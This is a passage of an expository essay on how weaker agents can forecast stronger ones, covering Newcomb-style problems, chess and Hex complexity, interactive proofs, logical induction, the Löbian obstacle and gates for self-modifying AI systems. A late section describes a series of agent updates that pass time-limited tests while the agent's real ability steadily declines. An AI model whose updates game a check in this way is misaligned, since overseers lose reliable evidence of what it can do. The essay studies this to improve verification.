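Gary Drescher, who works on decision theory, proposed a sharper case in 2010. Vladimir Slepnev described it on LessWrong the following year as a problem in which an agent with a lot of computing power can do worse than one with little. It is a form of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice that Nozick made famous. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

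The predictor is usually assumed to be very powerful, but in Drescher's version, called *agent simulates predictor*, it is much weaker than the agent. It can't run the agent's program, but it can reason about how the agent is designed. The agent can run the predictor's entire program, and picks whatever pays most given everything it has worked out.

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
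2. If the box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. The agent takes both in either case.
3. The predictor can't carry out the simulation in step 1, but it can follow the argument in step 2. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes.
4. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent goes home with $1,000.

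A weaker agent might do much better. If it can't simulate the predictor, it may reason that the predictor has probably foreseen its choice, whatever that is, and take only the opaque box. A predictor that can follow this reasoning will have put the million in that box, so someone who bet that the stronger agent would collect more money would lose.

This case is consistent with Vinge's Principle, even though a weak predictor has foreseen exactly what a strong agent will do. The principle is about foreseeing *all* of an agent's moves, and this one is as easy to foresee as a forced reply in chess. The agent is in Ann's position, since the predictor moves first and can count on the agent to see that move and respond as well as it can.

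Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent has made a mistake. According to *causal decision theory*, it should choose the action that will cause the best results. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case. A defender of the theory would say the agent chose correctly and the predictor rewards people for choosing badly. On this view, the simulation also did no harm, because the agent would have taken both boxes without it.

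Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news. Without the simulation, taking one box is good news because it suggests that the million is there. After the simulation, the agent already knows what the box contains, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, and it takes both boxes. An evidential agent may therefore want to avoid running the simulation. If the predictor can work out that the agent will abstain and then take one box, abstaining is worth almost a million dollars. Avoiding information is a strange thing for a theory of rational choice to recommend, but Ann would also have been better off blindfolded if Ben could see the blindfold.

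*Updateless decision theory*, which grew out of discussions on LessWrong, tells the agent to choose the best overall policy in advance and follow it whatever it learns later. Taking one box, even if the simulation shows that the box is empty, seems to be the best policy here. A predictor that can verify this policy will fill the box, so the agent never ends up with nothing. But the problem was designed to be hard for this theory too. Updateless agents were meant to set aside what they observe, such as the colour of a light, and still use everything they can prove. The agent learns the predictor's decision by calculating it, as it might calculate a digit of pi, rather than by observing it, so a theory that lets the agent use its calculations leads it back to taking both boxes.

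The natural fix is for the agent to choose its policy before it does the calculation. Demski has proposed a method in which an agent thinks for a short time, picks a policy for using the results of its later thinking, and sticks to it. Nobody has a general rule for how long the agent should think before picking the policy. If it stops too early, it may not yet understand that the predictor's decision depends on the agent's policy, and if it thinks for too long, it will already know what is in the box.

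The repair also works only if the predictor can tell that the agent has sincerely settled on taking one box. If the agent's program is very complicated, a weak predictor may well be unable to tell. It might then fall back on what it expects of powerful agents in general and leave the box empty, in which case the agent would take the one box and get nothing.

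## What an outcome forecast costs to compute

A weak predictor rarely has time to work through a strong agent's program, so an outcome forecast is useful only if it takes far less computing than the agent's own decisions. Dennett's human observer, for example, needed to hear only one side of a telephone call to match the prediction that a Martian reached through an enormous calculation. But forecasts that take little computing have limited accuracy, because anyone who could forecast a game's results accurately enough could also play it well.

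### Turning forecasts into moves

Suppose a predictor can work out the result of best play from any chess position. On his turn, he forecasts the result after each of his thirty or so legal moves and plays a move with the best forecast. He then plays perfectly, using about thirty forecasts a move. (The position has to include the count towards the fifty-move rule, or he might shuffle his pieces around in a won game until it ended in a draw.) A perfect forecast therefore takes at least about a thirtieth of the computation that the most efficient perfect player needs to choose a move.

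Real agents aren't perfect, but a similar argument applies to them. Let V(s) be Kasparov's probability of winning from position s against a particular opponent, and let p(m) be the probability that he plays move m, which leads to position s_m. His chance of winning before he moves is the average of his chances afterwards, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it:

V(s) = Σ p(m) V(s_m) ≤ max V(s_m).

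A predictor who knew V for every position could always play the move with the highest V(s_m), without knowing which move Kasparov would play. Each move would be at least as good as Kasparov's, so he would win at least as often against that opponent. A player weaker than Kasparov therefore can't know Kasparov's exact chances in every position, just as he can't foresee all of Kasparov's moves.

Small errors in the forecasts add up over a game. If each forecast is off by at most ε, the move he chooses can be up to 2ε worse than the best one, so he can lose up to 80ε over forty moves. With errors of 0.1 percentage points, that is at most 8 points. With errors of 2 points, the sum is 160, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 100, so forecasts that inaccurate don't guarantee good play.

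A forecast that takes far less computation than the agent's own thinking must be coarse, unless the agent wastes most of its computation and somebody could play as well with much less. The forecast may be accurate for only a few positions, such as the start of the game, or it may give the same number to positions that differ slightly in value. An Elo forecast takes one line of arithmetic, but it gives the champion the same 99% whichever first move she makes, so nobody can use it to choose that move.

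Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to forecast the chance of winning after any legal chess move. It learned from estimates by the chess engine Stockfish, which took a twentieth of a second per move on positions from 10 million human games. To play, the program picks the move with the highest forecast, without looking any further ahead. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

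The network's forecasts take little computation to make, but learning to make them required a lot. The network learned from 15 billion Stockfish estimates, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years to produce. Its forecasts are also coarser than the results of a proper search. In a tournament between programs, Stockfish thinking for a second and a half per move had a rating 636 points above the network's, which implies that the network would score about 2.5 points in a hundred games against it.

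The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It sorted the chances of winning into 128 classes, each less than one percentage point wide, and in an overwhelming position many moves fell into the top class. It could then switch from one winning plan to another between turns, and sometimes end up with a draw or even a loss. To avoid this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network estimated a better than 99% chance of winning for each of its five best moves. Its forecast of a win was usually right in these positions, but it was too coarse to determine the next move.

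### Proving who can win without finding the moves

A predictor may need to forecast the outcome of only one position, and sometimes a short proof establishes that outcome with certainty. The standard example is the board game Hex, in which two players take turns colouring hexagons on a diamond-shaped board. Red tries to connect the top to the bottom, and Blue tries to connect the left side to the right. When the board is full, exactly one player has succeeded, so there are no draws.

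The mathematician John Nash showed that the first player can always win. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives his argument roughly as follows.

1. The game is finite and has no draws, so one of the players has a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player.
2. The first player colours any hexagon. He then pretends to be the second player and follows the winning strategy.
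3. If the strategy tells him to colour a hexagon that he already has, he colours any other one. An extra hexagon can only help him.
4. He therefore wins. But the second player was supposed to have a strategy that always wins, and they can't both win.
5. So the supposition is false, and the first player has a winning strategy.

The proof is equally short for every board size, and it doesn't identify any good moves. Nobody had found an efficient winning strategy for Hex when Demaine and Hearn surveyed research on such games in *Playing Games with Algorithms*.

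A similar argument works for Chomp, in which two players take turns eating a rectangular bar of chocolate whose top right square is poisoned. A player chooses a square and eats it along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its right. Whoever eats the poison loses. Suppose the first player eats only the bottom left square. If this wins, the first player has a winning move. If it doesn't, the second player has a winning reply. The first player could have won by opening with that reply instead, because it also removes the bottom left square and so leaves the same chocolate.

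The winning bite is easy to find on a square bar, but usually much harder on other rectangles. On a square, the first player eats everything except the top row and the right-hand column, then matches each bite his opponent takes from one with an equal bite from the other until only the poison is left.

Bodwin and Grossman asked whether finding the moves is hard in general when a proof of this kind already establishes who wins. They proved that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard for a broad class of symmetric games that includes Hex, and for another that includes Chomp. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts think the hardest of these problems take exponential time, although nobody has proved it.

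The proof for the Hex-like games starts from a half-filled Hex board, where deciding who can win is known to be PSPACE-hard. It combines two copies of that board with a red token and a blue token to make a new game. The new game is symmetric and has no draws, so the first player can win it. Taking the blue token is the only winning first move if Blue can win on the original board, but it loses if Red can. Anyone who could quickly find winning moves in such games could therefore quickly decide who wins from any Hex position.

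The result doesn't cover Hex or Chomp themselves. A good enough Hex player starting from an empty board might be able to win without reaching any of the hard positions.

The argument also doesn't carry over to chess, because an extra move can do harm there. In positions called *zugzwang*, a player would be better off not moving.

### Proofs about a program

A proof can also establish what a particular program will do. For instance, a simple sorting program takes each item on a list in turn and moves it left, swapping it with its neighbour, until it reaches its place. After the program has dealt with the first k items, they are in order. If that is true for k, it is also true for k + 1, since the program stops moving the next item exactly when the one on its left is no larger. Swapping never adds or removes items, so when the program has dealt with the whole list, the output contains the original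 items in order.

A reader of a proof that a sorting program is correct can be certain that the output will be in order without knowing which swaps the program will make. Ten different items can start in over 3.6 million orders, each requiring different swaps, and the proof covers all of them. The proof is the same length for a list of a million items as for a list of ten. The program's author can do the hard work of finding the proof, and the user only has to check it.

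This is a forecast about an actual agent, unlike Nash's argument. It resembles the thermostat owner's proof that his room won't get colder than 19°C. But it requires readable code and an exactly defined goal, and it assumes that the hardware works. A programmer might prove that a chess program makes only legal moves, but a proof that it will beat Kasparov would need a precise description of Kasparov. A neural network's strength comes from millions of learned numbers, which don't divide into steps that a person could easily follow. Turing's work on computability also implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever produce a given output.

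### A strong prover and a weak checker

Some proofs are too long for a weak predictor to read, but he may be able to check the conclusion by questioning someone stronger. In an *interactive proof*, a checker with little computing power asks a powerful prover questions that depend on random choices. The checker doesn't have to trust the prover, because a prover defending a false claim will almost certainly give a wrong answer.

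In a small example of the method, two coin tosses, x and y, each come out as 0 or 1, and White wins unless both are 0. The formula g(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when White wins and 0 when White loses. The prover claims that White wins three of the four possible games.

1. The prover sends the formula s(x) = x + 1 for the number of White wins at each value of x. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
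2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5, although no coin can land on 5. The prover must now justify s(5) = 6.
3. The prover sends t(y) = 5 − 4y for g(5, y). The checker confirms that t(0) + t(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The checker picks another random number for y, say 7. She works out for herself that g(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, which agrees with t(7), and accepts the claim.

If the prover had falsely claimed four wins, he would have had to send a different formula in step 1, such as 2x + 1, to make the sum equal 4. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so his formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random x. Here he would have to justify 11 instead of 6. He would have to keep making false claims until the checker exposed the last one by doing the final calculation herself. If she picks from a million numbers each time, the probability that she misses the lie is at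 most about two in a million.

A game with 80 coin tosses has about 10²⁴ possible outcomes, but the checker needs only 80 rounds. Real versions use curves instead of straight lines and do the arithmetic with remainders to keep the numbers small. If a short program could produce Yudkowsky's guesses about Kasparov's moves, a strong enough prover could in principle use the same method to convince him of what those guesses imply about the result, even though he couldn't add up all the possible games himself.

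Deciding who wins with best play is harder than counting the games White wins, because White needs a good move for every reply Black could make. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can handle this problem too, along with every other problem in PSPACE. A prover who had solved Hex on an enormous board could therefore convince a beginner that Red wins from a given position.

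A prover who wants to keep the winning moves secret can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the prover convince the checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says one is red and one is green. The man holds them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have less than one chance in a million of answering correctly twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the man can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

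Any claim that has an interactive proof also has a zero-knowledge one, provided that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and the prover uses them to seal his answers. Cryptographers don't know whether any exist (Quanta Magazine, 2024). With a suitable method of sealing, the beginner can be just as confident about who wins even if one-way functions don't exist, though she might then be able to open the sealed answers and learn the moves.

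The secrecy also depends on how many positions the prover will answer questions about. If he will prove the outcome of any position the verifier names, she can ask for a zero-knowledge proof for each position one move ahead, thirty in all, and play a move that leads to a win.

Like Nash's argument, these proofs are about perfect play. Demaine and Hearn report that a computer analysis of draughts (checkers) found that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. A champion will still usually beat a beginner. Kasparov couldn't give such a proof for the opening position of chess, because he doesn't know the result of perfect play. The same methods can prove that one program beat another, but only after someone has run the whole game.

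### What a track record costs

Most people who expect Kasparov to win rely on his results, but it takes a surprisingly long record to justify a very confident forecast.

If an agent fails each attempt with probability f, independently of its other attempts, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about e^(−fn) when f is small. This chance falls to 5% when fn is about 3. So after n successes and no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below about 3/n.

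| Successes with no failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that a chess player loses to opponents like us less than once in a thousand games, we would need about 3,000 games without a loss. At four hours each, those games would take 500 days of continuous play. One loss would raise the number of games needed to about 4,700.

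The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. After 3,000 straight successes, someone who started out thinking every failure rate was equally likely would estimate about a 0.03% chance that the next trial fails. Elo ratings can justify confidence with far fewer games, but only by assuming that results against other opponents carry over to this one.

The trials also have to resemble the case being predicted, as the failures of KataGo and the CoinRun agent showed. Suppose a predictor thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent has a flaw that never shows up in tests but always causes failure in real use. After 3,000 successful tests, the predictor should still put that chance at about 1%, ten times the limit in the table.

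A record of past results is much less useful for choosing moves. To tell a move that gives a 51% chance of winning from one that gives 50%, a player would need the results of about 20,000 games continued from each. With thirty legal moves, that would be 600,000 games for a single turn. Learning that Kasparov nearly always beats amateurs takes far fewer games.

### What is proved about exact prediction

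These methods work only in favourable cases. The *time hierarchy theorem*, proved in 1965, implies that no method can predict every program's output much faster than the program runs.

Suppose someone claims to have a fast predictor. Given any program and its input, with a total length of n symbols, the predictor forecasts in at most n² steps whether the program will output "win" or "lose". It is always right about programs that finish within n³ steps.

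1. Write a program D that reads the code of any program. D uses the fast predictor to forecast what that program would output if given its own code, and then outputs the opposite.
2. Give D its own code. D takes only a little longer than the predictor, so if its code is long enough it finishes within n³ steps, and the predictor ought to be right about it. (Adding comments to the code makes it as long as necessary.)
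3. If the predictor forecasts "win", D outputs "lose". If it forecasts "lose", D outputs "win". The predictor is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

The words "win" and "lose" could describe the result of a whole game, so the theorem limits outcome forecasts as well as action forecasts. But it guarantees only that a fast predictor will be wrong about some programs. D is an artificial program built to make its predictor wrong, and a predictor could fail on D and still be right about nearly everything people want to forecast.

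In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved a similar result for a more natural problem. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given chess position on an n × n board, with one king a side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. It is *EXPTIME-complete*, which means that a computer can solve it in exponential time and can efficiently translate any other problem solvable in exponential time into a chess position. By the time hierarchy theorem, some of those problems can't be solved in time that grows only as a fixed power of their size, so this one can't be either.

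*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the translation, which starts from an abstract game already known to be EXPTIME-complete. In that game, two players take turns, each changing one true-or-false variable at a time. Small groups of chess pieces act as switches for the variables, and White can force a win exactly when the first player can win the abstract game.

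Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The positions in its proof are also very unnatural. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) quotes Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's suspicion that players would struggle to reach them from any reasonable start. The difficulty of computing the outcome also depends on how the rules prevent endless games.

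| Rule for chess on an n × n board | Complexity | Proved to need more than polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the length of a game | EXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Draw after a limited number of moves without progress | PSPACE-complete | No |
| No position may occur twice | EXPSPACE-complete | Yes |

The middle row is closest to the chess people play, which has a fifty-move rule. It is the only one of the three for which quick solutions have not been proved impossible. It is also the version for which a single prover can convince a weak checker. When games have no length limit, the known interactive proofs need two provers whom the checker questions separately.

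### The refuted hypothesis

These theorems don't rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. That hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a logic problem in which n variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether any setting of them satisfies a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method takes exponential time. The new algorithms take about

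2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. As Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, points out, this is still more than polynomial time, and nobody knows whether P equals NP.

The time hierarchy theorem doesn't depend on any unproven hypothesis, because the program D directly refutes any proposed fast predictor. The chess result depends only on that theorem and the translation. Demaine and Hearn call such results one of the few kinds of true lower bound in the theory of computing. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) describes a simpler game, Linear Chess, that cannot be solved in less than exponential time. Its pieces stand in a single row, and only the two at the border between the sides can fight.

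Many other claims that a problem is hard did assume the refuted hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of these survive in a slightly weaker form if an older conjecture from 1990 is true. The refutation also makes no difference to practical forecasting. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm using the same grid method would gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

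Still, the refutation is a reason to doubt arguments that a forecast must take a lot of computation because nobody has found a method that needs less. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis since 1999.

### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

A predictor who can't finish a calculation still has to assign a probability to its result. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it treats the result as already certain. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that learns to assign good probabilities to such results before anyone has worked them out.

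The reasoner's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a mathematical claim pays a dollar if the claim is true, so a price of 70 cents is a probability of 70%. Every day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved claims. Traders buy and sell shares, and each trader is a program that must choose its trades within a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible winnings grow without limit.

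The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any such theorem prover, some computable sequence of prices meets this criterion. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), calls this a partial solution to the problem of reasoning without knowing every consequence of what one knows.

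The criterion is weaker than coherence. A reasoner that meets it, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a logical inductor, may hold conflicting beliefs for a while, as Yudkowsky did about Kasparov. It only has to avoid losing an unlimited amount to traders who can compute their trades in a reasonable time.

"Logical Induction" proves a theorem about any endless list of provable claims that a program can write down efficiently. The probability that a logical inductor gives the nth claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long for anyone to have found by then. Suppose a strong chess program and a weak one play a series of games, thinking for longer each time, so that working out the nth game takes 2ⁿ steps. If the strong program wins them all, the inductor eventually becomes nearly certain on day n that the strong program will win game n, long before anyone could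 calculate the moves.

The proof uses a trader who buys a share in the strong program's next win whenever the price is below 90 cents, and who limits how many unsettled shares she holds. She makes at least ten cents on each share when it settles. If the price fell below 90 cents infinitely often, her profit would grow without limit, which the criterion rules out. So from some day on the price stays at or above 90 cents, and the same argument works for 99 cents.

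Individual moves may have no pattern that an efficient trader can find. If the strong program's tenth move is a pawn move in 30% of the games, and no efficient trader can predict which ones, another theorem from the same paper implies that the price of "the tenth move is a pawn move" approaches 30 cents. The inductor would then be nearly certain of the result and unsure of the move, although it could compute both by running the programs if it had the time. Similarly, on day n it would assign a probability close to 1/2 to the 2ⁿth binary digit of pi being 1, provided that no quick calculation finds a pattern in those digits.

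These guarantees hold only in the long run and don't specify when the prices become good, so they don't help someone forecast a single game this evening. The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. Each day it runs a growing collection of traders and searches by brute force for prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. With only ten claims and prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ possible sets of prices.

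## Trusting a successor or adviser whose choices cannot be foreseen

A forecast about a stronger agent matters most when someone has to decide whether to put that agent in charge, as when a patient lets a surgeon choose the operation or an AI system writes the program that will replace it. Whoever decides has to approve all the agent's later choices without knowing what they will be.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls it *Vingean reflection* when an agent reasons in this way about a more intelligent agent, often its own successor. In the paper's example, programmers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war would keep producing plans that nobody had thought to check. Game theorists often work out what each later player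 would do and reason back from there. Vinge's Principle rules that out here because the successor is more able than the parent.

### Approving actions without listing them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 using agents that act only on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed the work in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, they thought real agents were unlikely to base all their actions on formal proofs, but knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

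Suppose a parent agent runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving, in a fixed system of logic called T, that the action is safe. It is considering handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule, also using T. The parent can't list the successor's future actions, but it can read the successor's code and reason about all its possible actions at once.

1. For every action b, if the successor takes b, then T proves that b is safe.
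2. For every action b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe.

The successor's actions appear here only inside *quantifiers*, phrases such as "for every action". According to Arbital, this is the form Vinge's Principle takes in the theory. The same restriction applies to what the successor will see and think.

The parent can prove line 1 from the successor's code. But if T is consistent and can prove that some action is unsafe, T can't prove line 2, the trust assumption, even though the parent already relies on T for its own actions.

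### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved the theorem responsible in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where T is any system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Then

if T proves □φ → φ, T also proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. The proof of this result uses a sentence that refers to itself.

1. Build a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
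2. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ. It can check its own proofs, so it proves □ψ as well, and therefore φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with the last step, this means that T proves □ψ → φ.
4. That is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. T can check this proof too, so it proves □ψ. From this and □ψ → φ, it proves φ.

Let b be the action of opening every valve in the plant, which would flood the plant with acid. If T proved the trust assumption, it would prove that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that b is safe, and the parent would be free to do it. The same argument applies to every other action. If T asserted the assumption for all statements, including 0 = 1, it would prove that 0 = 1.

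The parent can still rely on any proof it has read, because it has then proved for itself that the action is safe. But it can't accept all of the successor's proofs before reading them, and a more able successor is useful mainly because it will find proofs the parent hasn't found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. They looked for designs that *tile*, meaning that an agent with the design will approve successors with the same design.

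The obstacle also affects the standard logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that Löb's proof works for an agent's knowledge if the agent can consider self-referential sentences, knows the consequences of what it knows, knows whatever its logic proves, and knows that it knows something whenever it does. Most of these logics also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. An agent that met all these conditions would know every statement, including the false ones. The usual logic of belief has a similar fault, because it assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction but implies that it does. Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid the problem. Any repair must give up one of the standard assumptions, and he is unwilling to give up the assumption that knowledge is true.

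### Weaker successors and endless delay

A parent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system than its own. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A parent using T₅ can prove that whatever T₄ proves is true, so it can trust the proofs of a successor using T₄. But after five handovers the current agent uses plain T and can't approve another successor in this way. Each generation must also accept fewer proofs than the one before, even though the agents are supposed to be improving.

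Logicians can construct an endless sequence of consistent systems, each of which trusts the next. But agents that rely on such a sequence can fail, as Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* shows. An agent wants somebody to press a button eventually and doesn't mind when. It reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that somebody will press the button. Since it trusts the successor's proofs, it concludes that somebody will, and doesn't press the button today. Tomorrow the successor reasons the same way about its own successor. Nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that somebody will.

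### Changes that carry their own proofs

A parent that reads a proof of every change doesn't need to trust proofs it hasn't read. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes this arrangement for self-modifying programs. A *proposer* suggests changes to the system, called the *substrate*, and supplies evidence for them, which a *gate* checks. The proposer may be an untrusted language model, because only the gate has to be reliable. Amin argues that the idea has become practical because proof-checking software has improved and language models can now write proofs as well as code.

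In her example, the substrate is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the proposer may change how the interpreter applies a function to its arguments. The gate accepts a change only with a proof that it is a *conservative extension*, which roughly means that programs that already worked still give the same results. One change makes the interpreter treat a number in the position of a function as an instruction to multiply. The expression (2 3 4) then gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3, so the gate accepts the change. Another change would double every numerical result. The gate rejects it because (+ 1 2) would become 6, so no such proof exists.

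The proposer can change the gate's criteria, but only through another gate one level up. The small program that checks the proofs stays fixed, so it never has to approve its own replacement. This seems to be how the design avoids the Löbian obstacle. Amin leaves open which combinations of substrate and gate can't work together. Her gate guarantees only that old programs keep working, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that the new version is better.

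Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every new version that is a real improvement and reject all others. They construct a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then fails at its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, like the fast predictor that a program defeats by doing the opposite of its forecast. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help if it must be right about each candidate at least two thirds of the time.

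A gate that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad change if its proof system is sound. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design of this kind, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. But Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a new program succeeds where the old one failed, the proposer must prove that the old one failed, and it may have failed by running forever. No sound proof system can prove every true statement that a program runs forever.

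Most real checks on an agent's updates are tests with a time limit, and a series of updates can pass them while making the agent steadily worse. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly to get credit on the test. Each update makes it fast enough at one of these tasks and unable to do another, so its score rises while the number of tasks it can solve falls.

| Updates so far | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved given enough time |
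|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test score rises with every update, so the gate accepts them all, and the agent ends up able to do half of what it could at the start. Nobody in this example is trying to fool the test. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. Their impossibility theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, though it gives no reason to think a person would judge well.

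### From proof to probability

Developers approve a new language model without proving theorems about everything it will do. The model usually comes from a new round of training rather than from careful edits to its predecessor. Its developers can observe how it behaves in particular cases, but they don't know which cases it will meet later. An AI system that trained its own successor would presumably face the same problem, and the Löbian obstacle would be a small part of its difficulties.

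Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that the obstacle arises only from using formal logic. They replied that people use formal methods when they need extremely high reliability, as with autopilot software, and that many of the same obstacles had reappeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved claims so that no efficient trader can exploit them as prices, avoids some of these obstacles. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later opinions. If it supposes that its probability for a claim will be above 80% on some later day, then under that supposition it now gives the claim a probability of at least about 80%. It doesn't have to know what the later probability will be or how it will arrive at it.

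The self-trust theorem avoids paradox partly by being inexact. Consider a claim that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the inductor priced it at 40 cents, the claim would be true and a trader could profit by buying it. At 60 cents, it would be false and a trader could profit by selling. The price therefore settles very close to 50 cents, where small errors determine whether the claim is true. To allow for such cases, the theorem treats "above 80 cents" as a matter of degree near the boundary. It also holds only in the long run, and it covers an inductor's trust in later versions of itself, which use the same method.

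Trust between different reasoners is harder. Abram Demski's mentor page at MATS, a research training programme, describes a project in which he uses one inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI. He asks when the first should trust the second.

Demski has also worked on tiling for agents that maximise expected utility. With Hsia and Rapoport, he proved that an agent using a version of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself, under several assumptions, including coherent starting beliefs and logical omniscience. Logical omniscience removes the Vingean part of the problem, because an agent that had it could foresee everything a successor with a known program would do in any given situation.

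*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace omniscience with learning. It argues that if the agent misjudges its options by small amounts at three points in the original proof, it can expect to gain at most the sum of those errors by modifying itself. As the agent learns, the errors average to zero over time, provided that its choices in different situations are independent in a certain sense. The paper also gives versions without this condition, one of which requires the agent to keep exploring.

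An average error that approaches zero is a weak guarantee for decisions that can't be reversed. An agent that made a serious mistake in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make only seven in its first million rounds. Its average error would approach zero, but it would never stop making mistakes, and one bad change to its own goals could be permanent.

### When to let an expert choose

Philosophers have studied a closely related question about people and the experts they consult. The simplest rule, called *Reflection*, is to adopt the expert's probabilities after learning them. This rule fails if the expert is *modest*, meaning unsure that her own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. A person who supposes that a particular set of opinions is the expert one is then assuming something the expert herself isn't sure of, and so can't simply copy her probabilities.

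Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that to defer to an expert is to prefer, for any decision whatever, that she make it. They call this condition *Value*. Let π be the novice's probabilities, let O be any of the available options, and let S be the policy of taking whichever option has the highest expected value by the expert's probabilities. Value requires that

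E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O)

for every option in every possible decision. The novice doesn't need to know which option the expert will choose, because the left side averages over everything she might choose.

Suppose Ruth thinks she is equally likely to have disease A or disease B. She believes the expert will give A a probability of 90% if she has A, and B a probability of 80% if she has B. Each disease has its own treatment, worth 1 to Ruth if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Her expected value is 0 if she chooses for herself and 1 if she follows the expert, because she then always gets the right treatment.

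Now suppose the only treatment available is worth 1 if Ruth has A but −5 if she has B. Ruth would refuse it, since its expected value for her is −2, and get 0. If she has A, the expert calculates 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 and accepts it. If she has B, the expert calculates 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.8 and refuses. Letting the expert decide is therefore worth 0.5 to Ruth. If the possible harm were −10, the expert would always refuse, and Ruth would get 0 whether or not she deferred.

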